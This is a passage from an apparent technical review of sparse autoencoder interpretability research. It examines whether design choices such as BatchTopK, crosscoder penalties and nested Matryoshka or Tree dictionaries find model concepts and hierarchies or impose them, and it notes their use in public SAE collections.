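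Hindupur and colleagues also point out that concepts differ in dimension. A TopK SAE with k = 4 uses four latents on every input, which is more than a concept with a single direction needs and too few for one that varies along six independent directions. BatchTopK relaxes this constraint by letting inputs in the same batch use different numbers of latents.

The researchers tested these ideas on toy data, partly artificial activations and natural datasets. SAEs failed to recover concepts that a flat boundary could not separate, or that differed in dimension, when the design ignored these properties. A new design that allowed for both properties found concepts that the others had missed. The toy results are the most convincing because the researchers knew what the dictionary should contain. On natural data, a concept that appears only under a new design might be something the older designs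 missed, or it might be an artifact of the new assumptions.

The crosscoders fit this account. The L1 crosscoder's summed penalty builds in the assumption that models differ by having exclusive concepts, and training with it produced thousands of latents that appeared exclusive. BatchTopK favours shared concepts, and training with it produced few exclusive latents or none. The two results are still not equally good. Latent Scaling compares each latent with the base model's actual activations, and by that test most of the latents the L1 crosscoder marked as exclusive were not.

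### Whether nesting finds a hierarchy or supplies one

Nested and tree-shaped dictionaries learn general latents with more specific ones beneath them. This arrangement may not reflect how the model organises its concepts, because the training objective favours it and could produce it even if the model organised them differently.

A simple example counts against the strong form of the objection. Suppose a model has two concepts that never occur together and have orthogonal directions, one present on 15% of inputs and the other on 5%. A nested dictionary with prefixes of one and two latents could learn a spurious parent latent that covers both. The small prefix would then have an error of 0.15 sin²θ + 0.05 cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the parent latent and the more common concept. This error is lowest at θ = 0, where the latent represents only the more common concept. Nesting therefore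 doesn't reward a category whose members share no direction, so a general latent that also fires on its members is some evidence that their activations have something in common.

But the shared part need not be a category that the model uses. As with absorption, the activations w₁ and w₁ + w₂ could equally come from a parent and child feature or from two unrelated features whose directions overlap. An ordinary SAE describes them with an absorbed pair of latents, while a nested SAE describes them with a parent and a child. Each SAE's training leads it to the same description whichever account of the model is right, so neither the absorbed pair nor the parent latent is evidence about whether the model uses a hierarchy.

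The order of the latents is also a poor measure of how general they are. Training fills the small prefixes with the latents that reduce the error most, which depends on how often a feature occurs and how strong it is. A latent for the word "the" could reduce the average error more than a latent for chemical elements as a group, and so end up in the first prefix although it is far more specific. A parent is always at least as common as its child, so a real hierarchy should come out in roughly the right order, but a list sorted only by frequency would look similar.

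The researcher also chooses the number of levels. Cao and colleagues trained Tree and Matryoshka SAEs on the same layer with two levels and with four. Each dictionary has to spread its latents over the number of levels it was given, whatever the model's structure, so a two-level dictionary cannot show that a concept has four levels.

Researchers usually identify a parent latent by checking that it fires whenever the child does, but this check can find false hierarchies. In one Tree SAE, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" passed as the parent of two narrower time latents. It also passed as the parent of a latent for political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", because it happened to fire weakly on them. If the gate had made the political latent depend on this parent, it would have encouraged this weak firing, since the child could not fire otherwise. In another Tree SAE,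 a latent with no clear meaning fired on 20% of tokens and looked like the parent of many unrelated latents.

Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition. They train a probe to recognise the inputs on which the child fires, and require the decoder directions of both parent and child to be among the five that best match the probe's direction. This condition rejects the political latent. Pairs from the Tree SAE met both conditions much more often than pairs from the other designs.

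That comparison is less informative about the model than it looks. Cao and colleagues prove that their loss, together with the gate, makes the parent's direction align with the child's concept, which is close to what the second condition measures, so the high score shows that training achieved its aim. A more informative control would be to train the same design on artificial activations with no hierarchy and count how many pairs pass. The toy experiments with Matryoshka SAEs cover only data with a known hierarchy, where, according to Cao and colleagues, the SAEs correctly learned the parents and children.

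Interpretability scores cannot replace such a control. The Tree and Matryoshka SAEs did about equally well on automatic descriptions, but nearly frozen dictionaries also score well on tests of this kind, as Shi and colleagues note. For a particular parent-child pair, an edit inside the model would be better evidence. If the model uses the general category, changing the parent's direction should affect all of its children in the same way, including those the dictionary has not assigned to it.

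### Which objectives public dictionaries use

Public collections of SAEs have begun to adopt these changes. Llama Scope, a 2024 collection for Llama 3.1 8B, used a variant of TopK, and Google DeepMind's original Gemma Scope used JumpReLU without nesting. Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025 for its Gemma 3 models, added Matryoshka training, partly to correct flaws found in the first collection. The absorption rates that Chanin and colleagues measured on the original collection therefore do not apply to the new one. The general latents in the new dictionaries should have fewer gaps, but there is more reason to check whether they contain parts of correlated features.
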